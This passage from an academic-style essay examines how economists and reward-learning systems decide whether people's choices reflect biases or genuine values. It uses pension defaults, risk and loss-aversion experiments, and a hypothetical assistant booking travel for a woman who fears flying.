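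This supports including the burden on recipients in C, the cost of a correction to people who don't need it. Willingness to pay does not measure the wrong that Waldron describes, since someone may happily pay for a service that secretly manipulates her. The method also assumes that people judge correctly what the reports are worth to them. If a household dislikes the reports only because it underestimates how much they save, its refusal to pay may be a mistake, and researchers must again decide which choices to trust.

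Sunstein answers these worries with a presumption in favour of letting people decide. Outsiders should treat each person as the best judge of what is good for her, as long as she is "adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioral biases". Regulators may override this presumption if even an informed and unbiased choice would give someone a life that is bad on any reasonable account, but Sunstein thinks they should be very slow to do so because people can live well in many different ways. Waldron could accept much of this in practice, but he would not agree that people's claim to decide depends on their being free of bias.

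The presumption protects people only once somebody has decided that they are not biased, which is often the point in dispute. To help settle it, Sunstein proposes asking what people choose under each of four conditions: when they are informed, when they choose actively instead of accepting a default, when they are free of biases such as excessive optimism or a bias towards the present, and when they consider everything relevant.

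An observer can largely answer the questions about information and defaults without first classifying anything as a bias. The assistant can show Marta the figures and ask her to pick. The other two questions are harder to answer neutrally. A researcher can't find people who are free of a bias towards the present without already knowing which kinds of impatience are biases. He also can't find people who are attending properly without knowing how much attention each consideration deserves, which Infante and colleagues say nobody has explained.

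Sunstein also expects most corrections to address people's means, not their ends, much as a GPS helps drivers reach a destination they have chosen. But he admits that this depends on how one describes the ends. If they are described generally enough, they put almost no limit on what a corrector may do. Driving is a good choice for Marta if her end is to avoid terror, but if her end is a good life, avoiding terror is only a means, and an outsider can call it a mistaken one.

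In one passage, Sunstein goes further and suggests that if people choose the wrong sort of life, the cause is probably a lack of information or a bias, even if nobody can identify it. This would let anyone who thinks a person has chosen badly infer a bias from that opinion alone. An assistant that thought Marta's long drives were a waste of her life could conclude that her reasoning must be flawed, and the presumption would no longer protect her.

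Suppose, then, that the assistant shows Marta the crash figures, she understands them, and she actively chooses to drive. The only condition left to settle is whether she is free of bias, which depends on her dread of flying. Behavioural scientists use the term "probability neglect" for strong feelings about a bad outcome that take little account of how unlikely it is. If her dread fits that description and counts as a bias, the presumption doesn't apply and the assistant may keep correcting her. If it is simply part of what flying is like for her, she has met every condition and the assistant should book the car.

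## Welfare measures built on choice

Some economists try to judge what is good for people while deciding as little as possible about which of their choices reflect a bias. Their methods rely on little besides the choices themselves, so they differ mainly in how they handle choices that conflict. Marta turns down every flight, so her choices don't conflict, and another case shows the differences better.

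Suppose a company offers three pension plans, A, B and C. A worker, Daniel, keeps A when it is the default on the enrolment form, and B when B is the default. He never takes C.

### Accepting every choice

The simplest method is to trust all of Daniel's choices. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, the economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend the standard practice of calling an option better for someone if she would choose it given the chance. They don't claim that choosing it will make her happy. They think economists should study what people choose and leave it to others to improve people's goals.

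Daniel seems to contradict himself, because he picks A over B on one form and B over A on the other. An economist can remove the contradiction by describing his options in more detail. Gul and Pesendorfer did this for temptation, and Bernheim illustrates the idea with a man on a diet. If turning down pasta spoils the man's lunch, a salad from a menu that includes pasta differs from a salad from a menu without it, and he may sensibly avoid restaurants that serve pasta. Likewise, keeping A may differ from switching to A. Daniel then prefers keeping either plan to switching to the other, which is consistent.

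The extra detail makes Daniel's choices less useful to anyone acting for him. The company must choose a default plan, but Daniel has never chosen between keeping A and keeping B. Bernheim notes the same difficulty for someone who orders the dieter's lunch in a town with one restaurant. The dieter has picked dishes from that day's menu, but he has never chosen between being served a salad without seeing a menu and being served pasta without seeing one.

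Accepting every choice also risks the bias-as-value error. If Daniel keeps B because he wrongly believes that nobody can leave it, his mistake is counted as what he wants. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that welfare analysis always needs some assumption beyond the choices themselves, and here the assumption is that Daniel never errs.

### Ranking only what people never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep the simple description of the options and accept that choices may conflict. They describe a decision as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is the frame, such as which plan is the default. C(X, d) is what the person chooses, and G is the set of decisions that the analyst is willing to learn from. Option x is better than option y, written x P* y, if

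y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where x and y are both available.

In words, x beats y only if the person never chooses y when she could have x. Daniel's choices are as follows:

| Plans available | Default | He takes |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A |
| A, B, C | B | B |
| A, B | A | A |
| A, B | B | B |
| A, C | A | A |
| B, C | B | B |

He never takes C when he could have A or B, so A and B both rank above C. He sometimes takes A over B and sometimes B over A, so neither ranks above the other.

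The rule never ranks options in a circle. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, Daniel could not choose any of the three when all were available, but he always chooses something. The rule therefore still works for Thoma's flat-hunter, who takes D over C, E over D and C over E when offered two flats at a time. If she picks D from all three, D beats C and C beats E, but the rule doesn't rank D against E. D is then the only flat that no other flat beats.

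Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their rule never overrules a choice in G. It never ranks another available option above the one a person chose in one of those decisions. Every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options, so an economist who wants more rankings must either overrule some choices or leave some out of G.

A single mistake can therefore overturn a ranking. If Daniel takes A over C 999 times and then ticks the wrong box once, A no longer beats C unless the analyst excludes the slip. The rule also doesn't correct for a bias that appears in every frame. If Daniel always rejects C because he misreads its fees, A still beats C. Marta's car beats the plane for the same reason, whatever causes her dread.

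The rule can limit how much better one option could be, even when it doesn't rank the two. Suppose Daniel would switch from A to B only if paid more than $700 when A is the default, and from B to A only if paid more than $100 when B is the default. Having A instead of B is then worth between −$100 and $700 to him. If A carried an extra fee of $800, B would be better whichever plan was the default. With a $300 fee, the plans would remain unranked.

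### Leaving out a misleading frame

Suppose the form that makes B the default falsely states that B's returns are guaranteed. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to drop decisions made on such a form from G. On the remaining form, Daniel never takes B when he could have A, so A now beats B, and the range shrinks to a single figure of $700. If the false statement had been on the other form, B would have beaten A by $100.

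Dropping a frame can add rankings but can't remove or reverse any, because it only reduces the number of choices that might contradict a ranking. A and B therefore beat C whichever form the analyst drops.

An analyst who counts choices made on a misleading form loses a ranking he could have had. One who discards choices made on a sound form may get a false ranking, and if Daniel had good reasons for keeping B, that ranking would override one of his values. This is an argument for discarding choices only on strong evidence, although a missing ranking is also a problem for an assistant that has to enrol Daniel in something.

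### Mistakes as misunderstandings

In 2016, Bernheim proposed a test for deciding which choices a welfare measure should leave out. Under this test, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood her options or their results in a way that conflicts with information she had, and would have picked another available option had she understood. In his example, Norma has looked into a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She later misremembers, thinks the yellow box holds bananas and takes it. Her choice is a mistake if she would take the red box after looking again, but not if she prefers pears to apples, even though she misunderstood what was in the box.

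An observer can ask Norma what is in the boxes, let her look, and then see what she picks, without any theory of what she likes. This avoids the circularity that Bernheim finds in most studies of mistakes. Regret alone doesn't establish a mistake, because if she opens the box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may have changed her mind. But if she says she expected bananas, she has identified the mistake.

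The company could test Daniel in the same way. Suppose he keeps B because he thinks leaving it would lose him his employer's contributions, although the form says otherwise. If he switches to A once he understands this, keeping B was a mistake, and A ranks above B. If he understood both forms all along, both choices count and the plans remain unranked.

Bernheim wants a lot of evidence before he excludes a choice from a welfare measure. He criticises a well-known study in which shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax than when it was added at the till. The researchers treated purchases made when the tag left out the tax as mistakes. But their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax, so the tags may have drawn attention to it without improving shoppers' understanding.

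Bernheim distinguishes judgements about what people care about for its own sake from judgements about how to get it, and he deliberately tests only the second kind for mistakes. For example, he does not accept that someone's long-term plans must be her real preferences and her impatience a bias. He wonders whether economists who assume this are just "successful workaholics" who want everyone else to be more like them.

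Marta's dread passes Bernheim's test if she understands the odds and knows how a flight would feel. If she expects an hour of terror but it would fade ten minutes after take-off, she misunderstands what she is turning down, and refusing the flight may be a mistake. But if she foresees everything correctly and only wishes she didn't dread flying, the test gives no reason to correct her. It guards well against the value-as-bias error, but it accepts any bias that involves no misunderstanding.

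### Whether the test is neutral

Bernheim and two colleagues applied the test to investments. One asset grows $10 by 6% a day, compounded for 15 days. Another pays $24 after 15 days, which is the same amount to the nearest dollar. Suppose a man would pay up to $15 for the promise of $24 but only $11 for the compounding asset, and fails a quiz on compound interest. The researchers would set aside his $11 valuation and keep the $15. Judged by the $15 valuation, the most he can lose by misjudging the compounding asset is about $4, which happens if he turns it down at a price just above $11.

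They used this measure to assess a lesson on compound interest. Participants understood the subject better afterwards, and their valuations moved in the direction that should have offset a common tendency to underestimate compounding. But their decisions were no better overall. The lesson's motivational passages, not its mathematics, had changed their behavior, so they adjusted their valuations indiscriminately. A researcher who checked only the direction of the change would have judged the lesson a success.

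Robert Sugden, who helped develop the critique of the inner rational agent, doubts that the test is neutral. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he accepts the example of the boxes but not that of the investments. He compares a rate of return and a final payment to two languages, neither more correct than the other, and compound interest to the rules for translating between them. If someone can't translate between them, that doesn't show which of her two valuations is wrong. Sugden thinks economists who assume otherwise are judging ordinary people by whether they know the mathematics of rational choice.

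Bernheim (2021, *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*) replies that he counts only errors of fact or logic, and that he needs to assume only that investors care how much money they get and when. He also suggests a test that doesn't rely on a quiz, which is to see whether a person would pay to learn the final sum when she knows the interest rate, but pay nothing to learn the rate when she knows the final sum. If so, her choices would show that the two descriptions are not equally useful to her. This is a good answer to the comparison with languages if people do behave that way.

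Bernheim also defends leaving some options unranked. Sugden had called this part of the approach "rather unhelpful", a remark he later described as unfair. Bernheim answers that a range of values can still settle a policy question when the policy's cost lies outside the range, as the $800 fee did for Daniel.

### Judging opportunities instead of outcomes

Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, proposes measuring welfare by what people are able to choose instead of by how well their preferences are satisfied. A person's opportunities improve if she can still have everything she could have before and can now have something else as well. The criterion makes no use of her preferences, so it doesn't matter whether they are consistent.

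He compares this with choosing a pension at 30. A saver can know that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without deciding whether she will spend the money at 80 on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs. Thoma (2020) places Sugden's approach in the social contract tradition, in which the rules that govern people's lives must be justifiable to each of them.

By this criterion, Daniel is better off with a choice of A, B and C than with a choice of A and B. The criterion ranks neither A and B nor A and C above the other, because neither list contains the other. It also doesn't help the company choose a default plan, because the same three plans are available whichever one is the default.

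Critics object that someone can exploit people's mistakes without reducing their opportunities. In Sugden's 2004 model, rational traders compete to profit from consumers whose preferences are inconsistent, and the resulting economy satisfies his criterion. Suppose a provider adds plan D, which is the same as A but costs $500 a year more, and designs the form so that Daniel picks D by accident. He now has four plans instead of three, so by Sugden's criterion his position has improved, even though he is losing $500 a year.

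Sunstein makes a broader version of this objection when he says that the kind of life people are able to have matters most. Sugden answers that Sunstein is judging other people's lives from outside, whereas Sugden himself is advising citizens on what to ask of markets and governments. This explains why Sugden doesn't condemn plan D on Daniel's behalf. It is less clear why Daniel, who knows that confusing forms mislead him, should not ask the government to ban them.

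The criterion can also miss a value. The dieter would go out of his way to find a menu without pasta, but adding pasta still counts as an improvement under the criterion.

### When the cost of switching may be imaginary

Daniel's behaviour has a simple explanation that none of these methods uses. He may think A is worth $300 more than B but act as if switching plans costs him $400. He would then need $300 + $400 = $700 to leave A for B, and $400 − $300 = $100 to leave B for A, which are the amounts given earlier. The company could find out which plan he thinks is better by making C the default, because he would then have to switch to get either A or B, and he would take A.

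Goldin and Reck's *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2020) builds a model on this idea. A person opts out of a default only if her favourite option is better than the default by more than γ, the apparent cost of opting out. The actual cost to her welfare is πγ, where π is the share of the apparent cost that is real. If filling in the form is as unpleasant as Daniel's behaviour implies, π is 1. If he just forgets about it, π is 0. He might also be impatient and give the future benefits of a better plan only 70% of their proper weight. A real cost of $280 would then deter him as much as $400 would if he gave those benefits their full weight, so π would be 0.7.

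Persuading Daniel to switch from B to A changes his welfare by 300 − 400π dollars, so it helps him if π is below 0.75. His choices between plans reveal the $400 but not π. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, raise the same question about people who stay in an unsuitable health plan or don't claim benefits they are entitled to.

Goldin and Reck fitted their model to pension choices at an American company that added 50 cents to every dollar its workers saved, up to 6% of their pay. The median salary was $40,000, and the average worker acted as if opting out cost $2,028. For a tenth of workers, the apparent cost was more than 15% of salary. They compared two policies, a default saving rate of 6% and a rule that everyone must choose a rate. The losses below are shares of annual pay, measured against an ideal in which all workers get the rate they prefer without effort.

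| | None of the apparent cost is real | All of it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Default saving rate of 6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Everyone must choose | 0 | 4.4% |

Making everyone choose is better if less than 8% of the apparent cost, or about $160 per worker, is real. Above that, the 6% default is better. Goldin and Reck suspect the real cost is below the threshold. At the median wage of $19 an hour, $160 is more than eight hours' work. The form usually takes less than an hour, although researching the options takes longer.

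But making everyone choose is the riskier policy. It saves 0.4% of pay if workers' reluctance is a bias, but loses 3.9% if the reluctance reflects a real burden. Mistaking a value for a bias therefore loses about ten times as much here as the reverse. If these are the only two possibilities, the threshold rule for Marta's assistant implies that the company should make everyone choose only if it is more than 91% sure that the reluctance is a bias.

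Goldin and Reck average over the possible values of π. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average loss is 2.3% of pay when everyone must choose and 0.4% with the default. The workers who opt out of a default are mostly those who find it easy, so it matters little whether their costs are real. Requiring everyone to choose also affects the workers who find it hardest.

These losses hold only if workers choose well once they do choose. If they save too little when they choose, the case for making them choose weakens further. Goldin and Reck calculate that this case disappears, even if none of the apparent cost is real, once workers who choose for themselves save about 7% less than they should. For larger shortfalls, the best default rises above 6%, eventually to the plan's maximum of 15%. Correcting only the workers' inertia could leave them worse off, because inertia had been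 keeping some of them at a higher saving rate than they would have picked.

In more reassuring work on pension defaults, Bernheim and two colleagues found that the best default hardly depended on which choices they trusted. Goldin and Reck find the same when the company chooses only among ordinary default rates, since 6% is then best for every value of π. The disagreement starts when the company can also make everyone choose.

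### Acting without a ranking

The methods differ in how much they can tell an assistant that has to enrol Daniel in a plan:

| Method | A and B against C | A against B | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every choice | Both better | Whichever he kept | Any bias counts as a value |
| Rank only what he never reverses | Both better | No ranking, unless the analyst drops a form | A bias present in every frame counts as a value |
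| Drop choices based on misunderstanding | Both better, if he understands C | No ranking, unless he misunderstood one form | A bias without misunderstanding counts as a value |
| Compare opportunities | No ranking | No ranking | Exploited mistakes go uncorrected |
| Estimate the cost of switching | Both better | A better, but switching may not be worth it | Either error, depending on π |

When a person's choices don't rank the options, Bernheim advises admitting it and looking for more evidence. A researcher can do that, but the assistant has to put something on the form. If it makes B the default, Daniel will stay in B, so the assistant will have picked an option for him even though his choices didn't show which was better.

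The assistant would be wrong to treat unranked plans as equally good. If it did, it could move Daniel from A to B, since neither beats the other. It could then move him from B to a version of A that costs $50 more, because A's advantage over B would still lie between −$150 and $650. Each step would look harmless, yet he would end up with his original plan and $50 less. The assistant can avoid this by moving him only to plans that beat his current one, but he will then stay in whichever plan he started with.

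The assistant could instead ask him to choose without a default. Suppose one plan is worth $300 more to him than the other, he would pick the right one if asked, and the assistant has no idea which it is. Guessing costs him an average of $150, so asking is better if the real cost to him of choosing is below $150. If the assistant is already 90% sure which plan suits him, guessing costs him an average of $30, so it should ask only if the real cost of choosing is below $30.

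## Testing whether impatience, caution and loss aversion are mistakes

An adviser who must choose for other people needs evidence about which of their habits are mistakes. Economists disagree about whether impatience, caution about risk, and loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain) are mistakes. Researchers can test a habit by pointing out that a person's choices conflict and seeing whether she revises them. They can also look for the habit in situations where its supposed motive can't apply, or find out whether she wants to have it.

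### Revising choices that conflict

Savage reversed one of his choices between gambles to follow the rule that lottery tickets that pay the same under both options should not affect the choice. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people similar gambles with imaginary money, showed each person an argument for the position they had not taken, and let them choose again. Few people revised their choices, and breaking the rule remained the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both positions before choosing. On gambles like Savage's, most people followed the rule but rated the argument against it as more compelling, a result that Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*.

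Reading an argument can also lead people to abandon the rule. When 147 people later faced such gambles for real money, the share who broke the rule was about 41% both before and after they read an argument. Of those who had broken it, 53% switched after reading an argument for it, but 36% of those who had followed it switched after reading an argument against it. So when people change their choice after hearing only one side, that is weak evidence that their first choice was a mistake.

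In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people set their own standard instead of giving them arguments. They described six rules to 110 people, mostly undergraduates. One rule was that someone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. For each rule, participants could have a choice determined by the rule or choose for themselves, and on average about 85% chose the rule. Participants then made 33 choices between gambles selected to provoke violations. Those who had chosen a rule broke it about as often as those who had not.

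The researchers showed participants each conflict between their gambles and a rule they had chosen. Participants could change the gambles, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone. In 468 conflicts, participants changed the gambles to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and left the conflict alone 37% of the time. They changed the gambles in 66% of conflicts with the rule about A, B and C, but in only 34% of conflicts with the independence rule, which is related to Savage's.

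People might revise because they defer to the experimenter, not because they see an error. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as picking C over A after picking A over B and B over C. Only about 10% of participants chose these opposite rules. When their gambles conflicted with one, they changed the gambles to fit it 20% of the time. So some people will revise to fit a rule that makes little sense, but less than half as often as for a sensible one.

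The contrast disappeared when the researchers tested the independence rule online with 500 people. Participants changed their gambles to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31%. Those who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their gambles about twice as often as they dropped the independence rule, while higher scorers did each about equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people use rules to help with difficult choices, but deference or confusion could produce the same result.

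A little deference can change whether a revision justifies overriding someone. As a rough calculation, suppose 70% of people who had made a mistake would revise their choice, and so would 30% of those who had not. An observer who first thought a mistake as likely as not should then be 70% sure of one after seeing a revision. With such evidence about Marta, her assistant would be just past the two-thirds threshold at which overriding her does less harm on average than leaving her alone. If deference raised the 30% to 40%, the assistant should be only 64% sure, and should leave her alone.

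### Reconsidering retirement plans

Benjamin and colleagues applied a similar test to investment. They asked 596 Cornell University students to choose between safer and riskier plans for retirement income, with imaginary money. They presented the same choices in several ways, for example by drawing a plan once as two successive chance events and once as a single event with the same overall odds. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, 26% of the choices in this comparison were at first inconsistent.

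The researchers showed students pairs of their choices and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. About half the pairs were already consistent. The returning students revised 46% of the inconsistent pairs and only 2% of the consistent ones, so they were not changing their answers just because someone had questioned them. But some may have taken the mention of an inconsistency as a hint. By the end of the second session, the overall inconsistency rate had fallen from 22% to 8%.

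When students explained their revisions, in 46% of answers they said they had made a mistake at first, and in 38% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The second explanation fits a view Bernheim and Taubinsky describe, that people form preferences when asked to decide rather than consult a ranking they already have. If so, a revision may create a preference rather than uncover an earlier one. Benjamin and colleagues checked whether students were moving towards the same choices each time. Choices agreed 68% of the time at the start of the two sessions and 72% at the end, a small gain but too large to be plausibly due to chance.

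One inconsistency was as common at the end as at the start. About 14% of the time, some students chose differently depending on whether they had reached a decision by turning down a safe plan. They might have been comparing their prospects with the income they had given up, much as a loss-averse person compares results with what she already has. But the researchers' model of such comparisons predicted that these students would take more risk, and about as many took less risk as took more.

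The students contradicted themselves less after reconsidering their choices, but their average aversion to risk didn't clearly change. The researchers estimated that the variance of the random error in their choices fell by about 70%. On the initial estimate, a typical student would have accepted about $72,000 a year for certain instead of an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000, even though the gamble's average is $3,000 higher. A person can be cautious or impatient in this way without being inconsistent. The experimenter then has no conflict to point out to her, so testing whether her caution or impatience is a mistake requires another method.

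### Caution where there is no risk

People typically value a 10% chance of $25 at more than $2.50 and a 90% chance at less than $22.50. With losses, their willingness to take risks reverses, so they pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing money and less than the expected loss to avoid a large chance. Psychologists and economists have often explained this "fourfold pattern" by people's feelings about risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the pattern also appears when there is no risk.

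He asked 184 people online to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. In the lotteries, he paid the contents of one randomly chosen box, while in the riskless versions, which he calls mirrors, he paid the average of all 100. A set with $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten was therefore worth exactly $22.50 as a mirror, and anyone who valued it at less was making a mistake.

Participants made such mistakes in the same directions as in the lotteries. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors, and people who showed it strongly in one setting tended to show it strongly in the other. Loss aversion was 80% as strong. A mirror with $14 in half the boxes and a loss of $10 in the other half pays a certain $2, but many people preferred getting nothing to taking mirrors of this kind. Only 14% of participants showed the usual patterns in the lotteries but not in the mirrors. Oprea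 concluded that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth, and that policymakers should not treat them as preferences.

His result was weaker in a version with 113 students and stakes five times as high. There the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

*Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* (Banki and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses Oprea's data and instead attributes the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to the 75% of participants who got at least one comprehension question wrong. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, reports that the median participant among the other 25% priced the mirrors correctly and still showed the fourfold pattern in the lotteries. It also reports that 21% of Oprea's participants valued a smaller chance of winning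 more than a larger one, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

Confusion alone can produce the fourfold pattern, even if nobody has any preference about risk. Suppose four-fifths of people value every option at its average payment, and the rest pick a number at random between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. The mean valuation of a 10% chance of $25 is $4.50, which is $2 above its average payment. The mean valuation of a 90% chance is $20.50, which is $2 below.

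Oprea replied that mistakes in the mirrors and deviations in the lotteries are about as closely correlated among people who made no errors in training. He also regards the shortcuts people take with a confusing task as part of what he set out to measure. That is a fair answer if people took the same shortcuts in the older experiments on risk, but the critics point out that those experiments produced far fewer incoherent answers. Simpler experiments, in which people chose between just two options, haven't resolved the dispute. People treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically in a follow-up by Vieider that Oprea cites, but very differently in one by George Wu that Data Colada describes.

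A financial adviser who had read only Oprea's paper would have good reason to correct a client who gave up $2.50 on average to avoid a 10% chance of getting nothing. After reading the reanalysis, the adviser would have reason to respect the same choice, provided the client understood it.

A habit that persists where its supposed motive can't operate also isn't always a mistake. Suppose Marta refused even to sit in a flight simulator, which cannot crash. Her refusal would show that fear of a crash was not her only motive, but she might also be avoiding the dread she would feel inside, and be right to avoid it. Undervaluing a mirror is a mistake because the right answer is a known sum of money, but nobody has such an answer for an hour in a simulator.

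### Caution that is really inertia

Some apparent caution may come from sticking with a default rather than from fear or confusion. When an employer makes a share fund the pension default, a worker who had held no shares because she dislikes risk should move her money out, while one who had just never changed the default will leave it there. Choukhmane and de Silva (2024), in *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, compared workers' active choices under different defaults in American pension plans. They estimate that 94% of investors would want to hold shares if there were no barriers to taking part.

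These estimates allow for real caution. Someone with the average estimated risk aversion would accept a guaranteed income of about $65,000 a year in place of an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. An adviser would probably help her by moving her into shares, but would not help her by ignoring risk altogether.

Economists sometimes call inertia a mistake because it is too strong to reflect a plausible preference. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes Ben Handel's study of a large American firm where workers acted as if changing health plans cost them about $2,000. Many workers also stayed in a plan even after another became the better choice no matter what happened to their health. This is much stronger evidence of a mistake because it doesn't depend on how cautious they should be.

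Correcting this mistake could still have done harm. Handel estimated that workers would be better off if they switched plans more readily and prices stayed the same. But healthier workers would leave the more generous plans, whose prices would then rise and drive out more people. Once he allowed for this, he estimated that more switching would make workers worse off overall. So even when a habit is shown to be a bias, leaving it alone may do less harm than correcting it.

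### Whether people want to be less impatient

Impatience is harder to test in this way because a person may sincerely want the money now. One approach is to offer her a commitment device, such as a savings account that she can't withdraw from before a certain date. If she accepts, she seems not to trust her later choice. A refusal is harder to interpret.

Suppose a woman will receive a bonus next month. Spending it would bring her pleasure worth 100 at once, and saving it would bring later benefits worth 120. When the money arrives, she will count those later benefits at only 70% of their value, or 84, so she will spend it. Today she would rather save it, so locking it away would gain her 20.

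She may still refuse the lock if she might need the money. Suppose the cash would be worth 220 to her in an emergency and 100 otherwise. If the chance of an emergency is one in ten, leaving the money unlocked is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 220 = 112 on average. The locked account is worth 120, so she takes it. If the chance is one in four, leaving the money unlocked is worth 130, so she refuses the lock, although her impatience hasn't changed.

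Someone who doesn't foresee her own impatience will also refuse the lock, because she expects to save without help. Someone who has thought about it carefully and values the later benefits at only 84 will refuse it as well. Both will spend the bonus, but only the first woman's spending is a mistake. So if few people want a commitment device, an observer can't conclude that few people are impatient by mistake.

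Asking the two women about their plans a month ahead would help, since only the first would say she intended to save. But treating her spending as the mistake assumes that her plan should count for more than her later choice, which Bernheim refuses to assume. Commitment devices raise the same difficulty, because taking one up shows that a person's earlier self wants to restrain her later self, but not which of them is right. The evidence is stronger if she still approves of the device when the bonus arrives and she can't spend it.

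### A considered view about risk

A habit that departs from economists' standard theory may still reflect a value. Thoma argues that methods for removing bias from risky choices, like the one for the unconscious patient, can override a legitimate view about how much risk to bear.

Someone who prefers a certain $20 to a 90% chance of $25 may know that the gamble pays $22.50 on average and think that avoiding the chance of getting nothing is worth $2.50. Economists who leave out her extra concern for the worst result will conclude that she should gamble. They may describe this as helping her reach her goals, even though it ignores her goal of security.

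Oprea's mirrors could help an adviser tell her apart from someone who is confused. If she values the mirror at $22.50 and the lottery at $20, she can work out the average and is giving up $2.50 because of the risk. If she values both at $20, she has probably misjudged what the boxes are worth. Even a $2.50 difference doesn't prove that her choice reflects a considered view, since Oprea notes that risk may make a difficult calculation harder. The evidence would be stronger if she kept to her choice after someone explained the average to her.

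Her view also has to fit her other choices. A special concern for the worst result could justify taking the certain $20, but it gives her no reason to pay more than $2.50 for a 10% chance of $25. She would need another reason, such as enjoying the hope of winning. Many people do enjoy it, so Thoma's objection may apply to long shots too. But that explanation requires two separate attitudes, while confusion alone could explain both choices.

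The value of a gamble can depend entirely on how much of a person's loss aversion counts as a preference. Suppose a man counts losses double, as that patient did, and turns down an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. The gamble is worth −$25 if all the extra weight is a preference and $25 if it is all a bias. As a crude illustration, suppose Oprea's comparison gives the share of the extra weight that is a mistake. At 80%, the legitimate weight on losses is 1.2 and the gamble is worth $15. At the 54% Oprea found among students, the weight is 1.46 and the gamble is worth $2.

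An adviser may not need to settle the status of loss aversion to decide about a particular gamble. Suppose the man's extra weight on losses is either wholly a bias or wholly a value, and he can lose $100 in each case:

| Possible win | Loss from refusing, if it is a bias | Loss from accepting, if it is a value | Accept if a bias is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $5 | $45 | 90% |
| $150 | $25 | $25 | 50% |
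| $190 | $45 | $5 | 10% |

He refuses all three gambles, but respecting his refusal risks little with the first and a lot with the third. Evidence about loss aversion matters most for gambles like the second.

### Settled and open cases

The evidence that a choice is a mistake is strongest when the choice is worse whatever the person cares about, such as picking a health plan that another plan always beats or valuing a guaranteed $22.50 at $20. The evidence is also fairly strong when people choose differently depending on how the same odds are drawn, since many revise their choices when they see both drawings together. An adviser can correct such choices with little risk of overriding a value.

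Tests so far have not shown that moderate caution is a mistake, and an adviser has no good reason to treat it as a bias in someone who understands her options. Whether loss aversion and the fourfold pattern count as mistakes depends on a dispute about one experimental design. Whether impatience is a mistake remains open even when a person's plans and actions plainly conflict, because researchers can document the conflict without learning which she should follow.

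Marta's choices are consistent, so her assistant can't point to a contradiction. It could ask whether she would take a free course that reliably cured people of fear of flying. If she said yes, the assistant would have some evidence that she sees her dread as a burden rather than something she cares about. If she said no, she might be content with her fear, doubt that the course would work, or dread the practice flight at the end.

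## What wrong assumptions about human error cost in simulations

Researchers rarely know for certain what real people value, so they struggle to measure how much harm comes from misjudging those values. In a simulation they can measure it, because they write the reward function themselves. They program a simulated person to pursue that function imperfectly, let a learning system watch her, and compare the reward function the system infers with the one they wrote. The main experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2022, and some newer studies test language models instead.

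### How assumed rationality leads to each error

Most of these systems treat people's mistakes as random slips, which become rarer as the parameter β rises. Suppose Marta's assistant considers only two possibilities: the car is worth 2 more to her than the plane, or the reverse. Each trip by car multiplies the odds that she prefers the car by e^(2β). Most of the assistant's other customers like to fly, so it starts with odds of 9 to 1 that she prefers the plane. If it sets β at 1, five trips by car change the odds to about 2,400 to 1 in favor of the car. If it sets β at 0.1, the same five trips leave the odds at 3.3 to 1 in favor of the plane, and it takes 11 trips for the odds to favor the car.

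With the high β, the assistant soon treats her refusals as proof of what she wants. If they come from a false belief, it makes the bias-as-value error with great confidence. With the low β, it attributes her refusals to chance and books what other customers like, which is the value-as-bias error if she really prefers the car. If it had no prior expectations about its customers, the low β would only make it learn more slowly.

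A low β only postpones the bias-as-value error, because random slips would not make Marta drive every time.

### Overstating and understating rationality

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested both overestimates and underestimates of human error. A simulated person moved around a grid of 100 squares in four colours, with each colour worth a different amount to her. The system received five pieces of feedback, such as routes she took or her choices between two routes. It then planned a route using the values it had inferred, and the researchers scored its regret, where 0 was the best possible result and 1 was no better than moving at random.

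One version of the system fixed β at 1. It did badly when the person was much more erratic than that value implies, but when she was more reliable, it did about as well as a system given the true β. Overstating her rationality therefore did more harm than understating it, and Ghosal and colleagues advise erring toward a lower β.

Their proofs explain why. If she never errs, her true reward function is among the best explanations of her choices whatever β the system assumes. If she does err, her choice is improbable under the true function, and a higher β makes it more so. When she picks something 2 units worse than the best option, the formula gives that choice a probability of at most 14% if β is 1 and at most 0.005% if β is 5, which is low enough that the system all but rules out her true reward function.

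This is a good reason not to read every choice as a value, but it doesn't show that mistaking a value for a bias does little harm. The argument for a low β depends on the system having no initial leaning, so that it has only the person's choices to follow. Marta's assistant could instead fall back on other customers' tastes. Understating rationality also made the inferred values of the colours less accurate, even when the routes were just as good. That would matter to an assistant that had to weigh Marta's dread against the price of a ticket.

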